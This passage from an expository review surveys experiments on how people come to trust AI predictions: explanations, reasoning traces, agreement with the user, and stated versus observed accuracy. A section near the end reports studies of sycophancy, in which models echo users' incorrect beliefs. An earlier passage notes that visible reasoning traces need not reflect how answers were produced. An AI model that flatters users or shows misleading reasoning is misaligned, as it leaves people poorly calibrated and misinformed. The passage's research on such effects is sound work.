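Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong intuition about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Some disagreed with how much weight the explanation gave a feature, such as age. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable for that case. People without a strong intuition tended to look harder at the explanation and accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with it.

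Whether output looks right is a poor test when the user doesn't know what an error would look like. Feature-based explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though some of these effects were only marginally significant. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 61.1 per cent without AI and 60.6 per cent with feature-based explanations in the income task, and 60.0 and 64.4 per cent in the biography task.

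Participants who had first answered correctly often changed their answer after seeing a wrong prediction with a feature-based explanation. They kept the right answer in only 13 of 31 such cases. In four of the biography cases, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the AI.

Example-based explanations raised accuracy to about 71 per cent in both tasks, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone, probably because they included true answers. When the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people, participants could see evidence of how well it performed, not just how it worked. Because example-based explanations contain some outcome feedback, their success is only weak evidence for the value of process feedback by itself.

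The study describes people searching an explanation for something that conflicts with what they already believe. This description is more informative than the study's figures, because the sample was small and most participants had experience with machine learning.

### Visible reasoning text

Many chatbots now display text about how they are arriving at an answer. A *reasoning trace* is the text that a language model generates before its final answer. It gives the user process feedback, but it is less dependable than a route on a map, which at least shows what the planner proposes. A trace need not match the computation that produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear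 to show users summaries instead of the traces themselves.

In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot displayed "thinking" that had no connection with its answer. The 234 participants told the chatbot about a bad habit and a difficult feeling, and received advice. Some first saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds, which described the chatbot's aims as either giving expert guidance based on reliable knowledge or being emotionally supportive. One prompt generated this text, and a separate prompt, identical for everyone, generated the advice.

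With expert-sounding text, ratings on a scale of "understanding and trust" rose from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Only one of the four items on that scale is about trust, while the others are about whether the chatbot understood the user. Ratings of competence did not change significantly. The participants who saw no text also had no five-second pause, which some of the others took as a sign of careful thought. The experiment shows that a display with no information about the process can improve people's impressions, but it does not separate the effect of the text from that of the pause.

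Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured reliance in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* by asking 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire, first alone and then with a recommendation from a language model. In the first 20 rounds, both the person and the model had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the person also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula for the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the model did not have this rating.

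In these later rounds, people's final decisions agreed with the model 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a short reasoning text and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long one, so length made almost no difference. People who saw reasoning also gained less from the extra rating. Their accuracy rose by 15 to 16 percentage points between the two halves, compared with 18 points for the others. Part of that gap may reflect a better start, because visible reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first half, when following the model was a good idea. The increase in agreement is harder to discount, because seeing the reasoning made people more willing to accept a recommendation that ignored personality fit, even though the reasoning could contain nothing about fit.

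### Whether reasoning text makes wrong answers more convincing

Palod and colleagues tested whether visible reasoning helps people tell right AI answers from wrong ones or makes them equally more likely to accept either. They used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of the participants, who were high school graduates. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

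| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. This doesn't match their figures for traces, which led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments did increase acceptance of both, but by less than four points for wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also write that only two-sided arguments improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, but summaries did too, by smaller amounts.

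Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the standard error of a difference is roughly seven points. The increase from 60 to 75 per cent is about twice that, but none of the differences for wrong answers is much larger than one standard error. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that traces help people recognise right answers, but very little evidence about how they affect judgements of wrong ones.

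The participants' own ratings are the strongest evidence that appearance matters. Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and 35.6 per cent when they did not. Their judgements were right less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8 per cent) than when they did not (66.7 per cent). It is uncertain whether finding a trace helpful led them to accept the answer, because someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call the trace helpful. Participants most often found the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written these arguments afterwards and they could not show how the answer came about.

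*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, which did find the pattern that Palod and colleagues describe. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contained contradictory statements.

A model can do more to make an answer look right in a conversation than in a single statement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half of the time. These conversations persuaded people far more than a bare statement of which answer was correct. Participants who learned the correct answer after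 each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Those who did not get this feedback could not tell whether the model was always right or always wrong, even after five full arguments. The unhelpful model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, a difference that the researchers do not treat as evidence that either was more persuasive.

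### Errors that readers notice

Readers notice some flaws in reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short description of a social situation and a model's moral judgement with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers had altered the rest by removing a critical step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

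Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the texts with contradictions and 66 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of the sound texts, so the real detection rates are lower than these figures. Average trust was 3.2 out of 7 for sound reasoning, 2.9 for reasoning with a missing step and between 2.2 and 2.3 for reasoning with the other errors.

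A missing step does not look wrong on the page, so readers notice it only if they know what should have been there, whereas they can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences. Park and colleagues also found that a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with a neutral one, but did not change trust. Their participants were probably more alert than ordinary users because they were asked about errors first.

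Tidier presentation may not help people evaluate a model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning to 50 people. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often, and had high trust but little willingness to check.

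### When looking right is a useful sign

A plausible appearance is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers look plausible more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that a plausible answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that look plausible ÷ share of wrong answers that look plausible)

Suppose a system gives 70 right answers in 100. An expert finds 90 per cent of the right answers plausible and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. An answer she finds plausible therefore has an 87.5 per cent chance of being right, up from 70 per cent. A newcomer finds nearly everything plausible, including 96 per cent of the right answers and 93 per cent of the wrong ones. An answer he finds plausible has about a 71 per cent chance of being right, so plausibility gives him almost no information. If he becomes more confident because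 an answer looks good, his calibration gets worse.

The experiments broadly support this difference between experts and newcomers. Among participants in Palod and colleagues' study who saw only the answers, those who said they knew the solution judged 80 per cent of the answers correctly, while those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Jones and colleagues found that arguments for the truth were more persuasive than arguments for falsehoods only among people who were already very confident in their own answer.

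A reasoning trace may still help newcomers judge an answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who could not solve a problem judged 59 per cent of the answers correctly when they saw the full trace, compared with 47 per cent when they saw no trace. This may be because raw traces contain hesitations and contradictions that a layperson can recognise. If so, a developer who edits a trace to read more smoothly could remove the signs that make it useful.

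Knowing the subject also helps people judge a system's answers more than its methods. Everyone in Nourani and colleagues' experiment knew cats and dogs well enough to tell whether each label was correct. But they couldn't use that knowledge to determine whether a classifier can succeed by looking at a patch of fur, and the students who had to judge such a method underestimated the system even though they had seen its results.

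## Predictions without feedback: judging a model by how often it agrees with you

People who already have an answer in mind can check a system by seeing whether it gives the same answer, without having to judge whether its output looks sensible. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people do this when nobody tells them how accurate a model is.

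Their participants predicted the outcomes of real speed dates. For each date, they read 22 facts about one person and the partner that person had met, such as their ages, how much the person valued attractiveness, and how attractive the partner had seemed. The participants predicted whether the person wanted a second date, saw a machine-learning model's yes-or-no prediction, and then kept or revised their own answer.

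The task requires no specialist knowledge, and people often feel sure of their answers. In a pilot study, 315 people made predictions about a pool of 214 dates and said how confident they were. Lu and Yin selected roughly the quarter of dates with the highest average confidence and the quarter with the lowest. Most people were wrong about some of the dates they felt sure about, so the researchers could create models that agreed with people when they were right, when they were wrong, or both.

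### Equally accurate models that agree more or less often

The first experiment had 301 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They began with 20 dates that people tend to feel sure about. The majority in the pilot study had been right about 14 of these. The model agreed with the majority on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the dates, depending on the group, but in every group it was right about 14.

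Lu and Yin kept the model's accuracy constant by changing its predictions in pairs. Whenever they made the model wrongly contradict the majority on one date, they made it rightly contradict the majority on another. The model that agreed least was therefore right about all six dates that most people got wrong.

Everyone then saw the same ten new dates, which people tend to feel unsure about, with the same predictions from the model. Apart from chance, only the earlier agreement could make the groups differ in their reliance. The researchers measured how many final answers matched the model's and how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Both measures were higher in the group whose model had always sided with the majority than in the group whose model had done so least, by 0.34 and 0.49 standard deviations respectively. Agreement increased reliance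 whether the model's new predictions were right or wrong.

Participants also reported more trust in models that agreed with them more often, and considered those models more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable. They had direct experience of the model but no feedback on whether its predictions were correct, and they apparently judged it against their own confident answers instead.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

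Agreement does carry some information. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for questions with two possible answers. If the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

When there are two possible answers, a user and a model agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a user who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent accurate model 62 per cent of the time and with a 60 per cent accurate model 54 per cent of the time. That difference is hard to notice in 20 cases. On cases where the user is right 90 per cent of the time, the figures are 74 and 58 per cent, so agreement deserves more weight when she has good reason to be confident. If she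 is guessing, she will agree with any model half the time, however accurate it is.

The formula no longer holds if the user and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a user believes that couples with shared interests always want to meet again, and this belief makes her wrong about six of the 20 dates she feels sure about. Model A was trained on other people's guesses, which contain the same mistake, while model B was trained on what speed daters actually decided.

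| | Right on the 14 dates she gets right | Right on the 6 dates she gets wrong | Agreement with her | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13 | 0 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Model B | 11 | 6 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

If she treats her own answers as correct, she will think that model A is right 95 per cent of the time and model B 55 per cent. She overestimates model A, the worse model, by 30 percentage points and underestimates model B by the same amount. Always following model A would lower her accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent, while always following model B would raise it to 85 per cent.

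The size of her error depends only on the cases she gets wrong:

agreement − accuracy = share of cases both get wrong − share of cases only the user gets wrong

A user who judges a model by how often it agrees with her overestimates its accuracy if it repeats her mistakes more often than it avoids them. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, all three models were 70 per cent accurate, but they agreed with the majority on 40, 70 and 100 per cent of the dates. A participant who shared the majority's views and took agreement for accuracy would have judged accuracy correctly only for the model with 70 per cent agreement.

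Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy in a different task. In their second experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice. Two advisers were right about 80 per cent of the time and two about 60 per cent. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent.

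Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, but agreement still raised trust. Even without feedback, however, accurate advisers influenced participants' revised answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, though this effect was on the border of significance. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that participants used their own confidence as a clue, since people tend to feel surer when they are right, and an accurate adviser agrees with them mostly at those times.

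This use of confidence can also mislead people. In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall, but one agreed more often when participants felt sure of a correct answer. Without feedback, participants trusted this adviser more than one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, they trusted this adviser less than one who agreed more often when they were unsure and most needed support.

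### After people learn the model's accuracy

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people saw the same 20 dates, along with predictions from a model that agreed with the majority on 50 or 80 per cent of them. The researchers then revealed that the model had been right about 50 or 80 per cent of these dates, without saying which ones. During the next ten dates, participants relied more on the more accurate model, by 0.39 standard deviations on one measure and 0.32 on the other. Earlier agreement had no significant overall effect on reliance.

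The second experiment may have missed a smaller effect because its two levels of agreement were only 30 percentage points apart, while the highest and lowest levels in the first experiment were 60 points apart. If halving the difference in agreement halves the effect, the second experiment had roughly a 50% chance of detecting it on one measure of reliance and a 75% chance on the other.

When the model was 80 per cent accurate, though, participants tended to rely on it less if it had agreed with them more. This difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the first experiment's. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt themselves when they learn that a model was accurate despite often contradicting them.

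Users who know how accurate a model is can reasonably infer something about their own accuracy from how often they disagree with it, even if nobody marks their answers. If the model is right about 16 of 20 dates, a participant who disagreed with it on ten was right about at most 14, and one who disagreed on only four was right about at least 12.

Participants who learned that their model was 80 per cent accurate still trusted it more if it had agreed with them more, considering it more competent, reliable and understandable, but they did not follow it more.

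The effect of agreement seems harder to remove when people see which cases a model gets wrong. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) used the speed-dating task and two others, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and judging whether people in photographs were over 21. Some of the 596 people in the main experiment had a decision aid that made mistakes where most people do. Others had an equally accurate aid that made mistakes only where most people are right. Participants' first answers matched the human-like aid in 74 per cent of cases and the other aid in 43 per cent, a gap about as large as the one in Lu and Yin's second experiment.

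In the first 25 cases, participants learned after each answer whether they and the aid had been right. They then estimated the aid's accuracy, learned its actual score, and went through 25 more cases without feedback on each one. Across both halves, they rated the aid with human-like errors about six percentage points more accurate than the other aid. When an aid contradicted them, they switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time if its errors were human-like and 26 per cent if they were not.

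The second of these differences is hard to interpret because the aids contradicted people on different cases. An aid that makes unusual errors often contradicts people on easy questions, where they have good reason to keep their own answers. Lu and Yin avoided this problem by giving everyone the same predictions when they measured reliance. The difference in estimated accuracy is more informative, because participants had seen the results and still rated equally accurate aids differently. Perhaps people remember an aid's mistake on an easy question better than a mistake they also made. Participants' own answers improved slightly more with the aid they rated lower, because it could correct more of their mistakes.

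### Confident and unconfident disagreements

People can also agree or disagree with a model on questions they are unsure about. Lu and Yin's third experiment separately varied participants' confidence about the dates on which the model agreed with them and those on which it disagreed. In every group, the model agreed with the majority on eight of 12 dates and was right on ten. Participants received no information about its accuracy.

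Lu and Yin expected people to rely more on a model that agreed with their confident judgments and less on one that contradicted them, but neither effect held in every case. Participants relied less on the model when they felt sure about the dates on which it contradicted them, but only if they also felt sure about most of the dates on which it agreed with them. Otherwise, their confidence in the disagreements made little difference to how much they relied on it.

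Participants' estimates of their own accuracy suggest why. Those who had agreed with the model on uncertain dates gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but also of their own. People decide whether to follow a model partly by comparing it with themselves, so someone who doubts her own judgment may keep following it even after it contradicts one of her few firm opinions.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the other two. Participants' actual agreement with the model differed between the groups, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight dates. This selection removed different numbers and perhaps different kinds of people from each group, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike.

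### Predicting re-arrest

A similar experiment found that agreement affected reliance much less. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. (*Homophily* is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself, and here the resemblance was in giving similar answers.) Participants first gave their own prediction, then saw the model's and could revise theirs.

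In the first phase, each participant judged five easy cases and ten hard ones. The researchers had trained two models, each about 66 per cent accurate, and the hard cases were ones on which the models made opposite predictions. By switching between the models, the researchers could show predictions that matched the participant's own on nine, five or one of the ten hard cases. In half the conditions, participants were also told whether the defendant had been re-arrested. In the second phase, everyone received predictions from the same model on 15 new cases, without feedback.

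People's second-phase answers matched the model's almost equally often at all three levels of earlier agreement. On some other measures, people who had not received feedback relied more on a model that had agreed with them on five hard cases than on one that had agreed on only one. They did not rely even more on a model that had agreed on nine. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the most agreeable model as redundant and the least agreeable one as prone to error. But the researchers made many comparisons, and a few of these results could be due to chance.

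Outcome feedback itself lowered reliance on the model. Among people whose model had agreed with them on one hard case, 66 per cent of second-phase answers matched the model's if they had received feedback, compared with 76 per cent if they had not.

Agreement did affect people's confidence in their own predictive ability. Without feedback, those whose model had agreed with them on five hard cases rated this confidence 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose model had agreed on one. Agreement on nine cases added about another 0.17 points, though this increase was not clearly significant. With feedback, the researchers detected no such effect.

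Participants had little reason for the extra confidence. They were right about only 45 per cent of the hard cases, so the model's agreement with them on those cases did not show that they were good at the task. A user may therefore become overconfident after a model agrees with her, even if she does not rely on it more than before.

### Why the two studies may differ

The most natural explanation is the difficulty of the cases. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases that people often got wrong. By Pescetelli and Yeung's formula, someone who is right about half the time learns almost nothing from agreement, so Fogliato's participants would have been sensible to ignore agreement on those cases. Most of them also agreed with the model on all five easy cases, so they had similar evidence that it could handle straightforward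 defendants.

However, this explanation holds only if participants could tell which cases were hard. Their accuracy was 45 per cent on the hard cases and 73 per cent on the easy ones, but their average confidence differed only slightly, at 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5. The hard cases may not have felt hard enough for participants to dismiss the model's agreement with them.

The form of the predictions could also have mattered. Lu and Yin's model gave only a yes or a no, while Fogliato and colleagues also showed the estimated probability of re-arrest. The two models disagreed on the hard cases, so at least one model's estimate was probably often close to 50 per cent. A participant who predicts re-arrest and sees an estimate of 46 per cent may not consider this much of a disagreement, but the researchers counted it as one because the model's answer was "no".

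Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the model was *well calibrated*, which means that its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70 per cent of the defendants given a 70 per cent chance of re-arrest should later be re-arrested. Participants may have taken this assurance as a sign of quality and looked less for evidence of their own. Similarly, revealing the model's accuracy seemed to reduce the effect of agreement in Lu and Yin's second experiment. Knowing that a model is well calibrated is less informative than knowing its accuracy, though. If 40 per cent of defendants are re-arrested, a model that gives every defendant a 40 per cent chance is well calibrated but cannot distinguish those who will be re-arrested from those who won't.

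The sample may have been too small. Fogliato and colleagues divided their participants among 18 conditions, because they also varied the payments for different kinds of correct answer. About 80 people at each level of agreement received no feedback. With groups of this size, the study would have had roughly a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as those in Lu and Yin's first experiment.

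The researchers suggest that similarity may matter less with algorithms than with people. Lu and Yin's first experiment counts against this as a general rule, because its participants knew they were working with a machine-learning model. The difficulty of the cases and the displayed probabilities seem more likely explanations, but neither study varied them separately.

### Assistants that know the user's answer

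Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy with conversational assistants, because users often reveal what they think before the assistant answers. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. An assistant that always repeats the user's answer is only as accurate as the user, even though it agrees with her every time.

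Users seem to trust agreeable assistants more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants put more trust in a sycophantic model's ability, reliability and integrity. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants with different instructions on everyday tasks. The one instructed to put accuracy before agreement was more accurate when users pressed it, yet users rated it less trustworthy than an assistant with no special instructions. They also found it less respectful, so its manner may partly explain the lower trust rating.

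The experiments by Jones and colleagues instead kept agreement constant and varied accuracy. Each participant first discussed four questions that they had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant that was always right and the one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, people could not tell them apart, which is what one would expect if they judged an assistant by how often it agreed with them.

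Agreement within a system can have a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that an AI system had combined from several kinds of data, and showed participants whether the separate predictions matched. People followed the combined advice more when the predictions agreed, although it was right 75 per cent of the time whether they agreed or not. They may have taken agreement as independent confirmation, as a user might when a model shares her mistakes.

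## Predictions with a published accuracy: the claim against the observed record

A user who judges a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with her is guessing at something its developer has probably measured. *Stated accuracy* is the success rate that a developer or someone else reports for a system, and *observed accuracy* is the rate users see in their own use.

As with a reputation, the user has to take somebody's word for a stated accuracy. Unlike many reputations, it is based on outcomes, because the developer compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The user can also check it against her own cases. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time should get about 18 of her next 20 cases right. If it gets only 11, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with that accuracy would do so badly only about six times in 100,000.

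The developer may still have been honest. Developers usually measure accuracy on *held-out data*, cases they did not use to train the model, and the user's cases may be different. If they are, her own record is the better guide, even if it is short. If they are the same kind of case, the claim deserves much more weight than a record of 20 cases. A model that got 450 of 500 held-out cases right and then 13 of the user's 20 has still been right in 89 per cent of cases overall. Users who always believe their own record will therefore sometimes make their calibration worse.

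### Five groups and one record

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust in it, using the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. In their first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions with a model's help. Four groups each read a different figure for the model's accuracy on a large set of speed daters (60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent) and saw it again beside every prediction. A fifth group got no figure. After 20 predictions, all participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

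The claimed accuracies were genuine. The researchers had trained four models that reached them on 500 held-out cases, and they used 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions. The groups therefore saw the same predictions despite reading different claims about the model's accuracy. Participants learned only the model's total score, not which predictions were right. Their "observed" record was therefore a second number from the researchers, though it concerned cases the participants had just worked through.

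Stated accuracy affected both reliance and trust. The table shows eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounted for.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final answers that matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Rated trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant, so the observed record weakened the claim's effect but did not eliminate it. The drop looks steeper in the table than it was because variance is a squared quantity. In standard deviations, the differences between groups shrank to a little under half their earlier size. Yin and colleagues do not test the drop, but a rough calculation puts the drop in switching at about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

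The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the behaviour. Participants gave both ratings at the end, when they already knew the model's score, so the "before" rating relied on their memory of how much they had trusted it.

Before the feedback, stated accuracy made a clear difference only between the lower figures (60 and 70 per cent) and the higher ones (90 and 95 per cent). Participants treated a model with either of the lower figures much like one with no stated accuracy, and they treated the two higher figures alike. After the feedback, four of the five significant differences in switching were between a claim of 60 per cent and one of 90 or 95 per cent.

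Half of the conditions offered a bonus of ten cents per correct answer, up to $4, on top of a flat $1.50. The Heuristic-Systematic Model predicts that such a bonus will weaken the claim's influence, but it had no detectable effect on reliance or trust and did not change the effect of stated accuracy. The bonus may have been too small to matter.

Nearly everybody relied on this model too little. Only 68 participants, or 3.4 per cent, were at least as accurate as the model in the first half, so almost all the others would have done better by accepting every prediction. The claimed accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent were too high for these 40 dates, but they moved reliance in the right direction.

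### A poor record and a perfect one

In the second experiment, 757 new participants read that the model's accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. The feedback screen then showed a record of either 55 or 100 per cent. Yin and colleagues report p-values for these comparisons, not effect sizes. If the four groups were about equal in size, the p-values correspond to the following differences between the two claims, in standard deviations:

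| Record | Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Matching answers | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 55% | Switching | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 100% | Matching answers | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 100% | Switching | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The claim had almost no effect after a poor record but kept most of its effect after a perfect one. Rated trust showed the same pattern. The remaining differences of 0.07 are far from significant, but each has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a modest effect could remain. The comparison between the two records is also rough, because participants with different records saw different dates.

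The asymmetry is odd if people simply average the claimed accuracy and the accuracy they observe. Say the observed record gets two thirds of the weight. The two claims would then lead people to expect an accuracy of about 57 or 67 per cent after a record of 55 per cent, and about 87 or 97 per cent after a perfect record, a gap of ten points in both cases.

The perfect record contradicted the claim of 60 per cent accuracy about as strongly as the poor record contradicted the higher claim. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time would get 20 out of 20 right only about four times in 100,000.

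The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, measured the effect of the record more directly. The stated accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent, and the accuracy people observed in the first half was 55, 80 or 100 per cent. In the second half, everybody saw the same predictions, 80 per cent of which were right. The observed record strongly affected switching and rated trust, whichever stated accuracy people had read, and had a weaker but still significant effect on the share of matching answers. People who had seen a poor record were therefore warier of the model in the second half, although they could not have known that its accuracy had improved.

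This experiment also complicates the finding that a model's stated accuracy stops affecting users once they see a poor record. After seeing a record of 55 per cent, participants still followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90 per cent than if it was 50 per cent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the wider gap between the claims, which was 40 points instead of 30. The wider gap seems insufficient to explain the result by itself. If the effect grew in proportion to the gap, it would rise from 0.07 standard deviations to about 0.09, a difference that would seldom be detected with groups of about 170 people.

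The second experiment may have underestimated the remaining effect by chance. People may also take a claim of 50 per cent to mean that the model is guessing, not just that its accuracy is low. The model with the poor record also stayed at 55 per cent accuracy in the second experiment but improved to 80 per cent in the third, which gave people more predictions worth following. The safest conclusion is that a poor record removes most of a claim's effect, but perhaps not all.

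### Comparing the model with oneself

Yin and colleagues then looked at how individual participants changed after the feedback. They considered three comparisons participants might make: the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, its stated accuracy with their own score, or its observed accuracy with their own score.

People seem to compare a model's record with their own score, and to follow the model more once they learn that it does better than they do. The other two possible comparisons don't fit the results. If people compared the record with the claim, those who had read a claim of 90 or 95 per cent should have followed the model less after learning that its observed accuracy was only 80 per cent. Instead, the share of answers matching the model's rose in every group. If people compared the claim with their own score, those who had beaten the claim should have followed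 the model less. But among the 176 people whose own score lay between the claim and the record, switching rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group.

The evidence for this is exploratory. Every group saw the feedback screen, so some of the increase may reflect tiredness or growing familiarity with the model.

One exception was a group of participants who read that the model was 90 per cent accurate, saw it get 55 per cent right, and scored even lower themselves. They should have followed the model more, but their reliance and trust did not change detectably. The gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have put them off.

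People may compare the model with themselves, which could help explain why a poor record weakens a claim more than a perfect one does. In a later experiment with the same task, people working alone were right about 54 per cent of the first 20 dates. A model with a record of 55 per cent is little better, so they have little reason to follow it whatever its developer claims. A model with a perfect record has clearly done better than they have, but they still have to decide how far to follow it, and a claim of only 60 per cent gives them a reason to suspect that the record was luck.

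The developer's credibility may matter too. If a developer promises 90 per cent accuracy and delivers 55, users may discard the claim because the developer looks careless or dishonest. They may still give some weight to a promise of 60 per cent after seeing 100, since the developer only looks modest. Yin and colleagues did not test either explanation of the asymmetry.

They conclude from the comparison that people should make some predictions on their own before using a model, to see how well they predict. This would help only if someone also told them their score.

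### Confidence scores beside the claim

Many models can also give a *confidence* score with each prediction, which is the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested how people weigh these scores against a model's stated and observed accuracy. Their 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task with a model whose stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent and whose observed accuracy after 20 dates was 55 or 95 per cent. Some participants saw only confidence scores between 50 and 80 per cent, and the others saw only scores between 80 and 100 per cent.

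In the second half, the model made the same yes-or-no predictions for everybody. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each kind of information changed people's responses in that half.

| Difference between groups | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
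| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The record had by far the largest effect on reliance and on rated trust. Confidence scores changed how likely people thought each prediction was to be right, but not whether they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that the wording of the question partly explains the effect on belief. Participants gave their belief as a number between 0 and 1 soon after seeing the confidence score in the same form, so they may have used the score as a starting point.

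The claim again had a larger effect after a good record than after a poor one, and this time the researchers could test the difference because everyone judged the same predictions. For switching, the difference was 0.41 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.64), and for rated trust it was 0.43. Together with the averages in the table, this suggests that the higher claim increased switching by about 0.4 standard deviations after a record of 95 per cent and hardly at all after a record of 55 per cent.

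However, Rechkemmer and Yin found no such interaction for belief in the predictions or for the share of matching answers. Their experiment strengthens the case for the asymmetry, but it is not an independent replication of the 2019 study, because Ming Yin worked on both and the task was the same.

### What people make of a percentage

People can judge an accuracy claim sensibly only if they understand what the number means. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants were right 51.1 per cent of the time when working alone, 61.9 per cent when shown the predictions of a model that was right 87 per cent of the time, and 74.6 per cent when also told the model's true accuracy.

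Lai and Tan then gave other groups a false accuracy figure of 70, 60 or 50 per cent for the same model. Reliance fell only slightly as the figure dropped. Even people who read that the accuracy was 50 per cent followed the model more than people given no figure. This figure should have discouraged them, because 50 per cent is no better than guessing between two answers. Their misunderstanding made them more accurate, since the model was much better than the stated figure.

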